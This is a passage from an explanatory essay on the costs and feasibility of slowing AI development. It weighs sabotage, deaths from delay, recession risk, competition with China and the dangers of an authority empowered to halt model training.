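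Sabotage has also had limited success. Around 2010 a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. Delaying an AI project by a few months might be worthwhile if the attackers used the time to negotiate. But the target would probably hide its next project better, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

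### What slowing down would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI defeats most diseases as soon as Amodei hopes, delaying it will mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, equal to almost 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

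Many people who fear losing control of AI would expect a well-used year to achieve more than that, and counting future generations would further strengthen the case for delay. By this calculation, someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 per cent, or who thinks companies would waste the time, should reject the delay. The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on what the rule slows. A limit on training general models could still let hospitals use existing ones and laboratories build narrow tools to design drugs.

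A sharp slowdown could also cause a recession. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, observes that AI shares fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, and that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. The risk of recession gives politicians a strong reason to resist such a slowdown, and that reason gets stronger as the investment continues.

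A slowdown would let those who don't comply gain on those who do. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sacks warned that an agency for approving models would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. By most estimates, that lead is only some months. Democracies could slow down further if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. Either way, a slowdown in one country can provide months of extra time, but the researchers who want years would need China to take part.

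Finally, someone would need the power to stop the race. An authority that could prevent anyone from training a large model would have to know where all the large computers were and what they were being used for, and it could exempt its friends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would not trust Amodei with that role because his company is winning the race. The American orders of summer 2026 suggest that a government could abuse the power too, because officials decided which models to restrict under few published rules. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by publishing the criteria, letting companies appeal to a court, and making the power expire unless they renewed it. But an appeal takes months, and in a fast cycle of self-improvement a developer could train several new models before the court ruled on the first.
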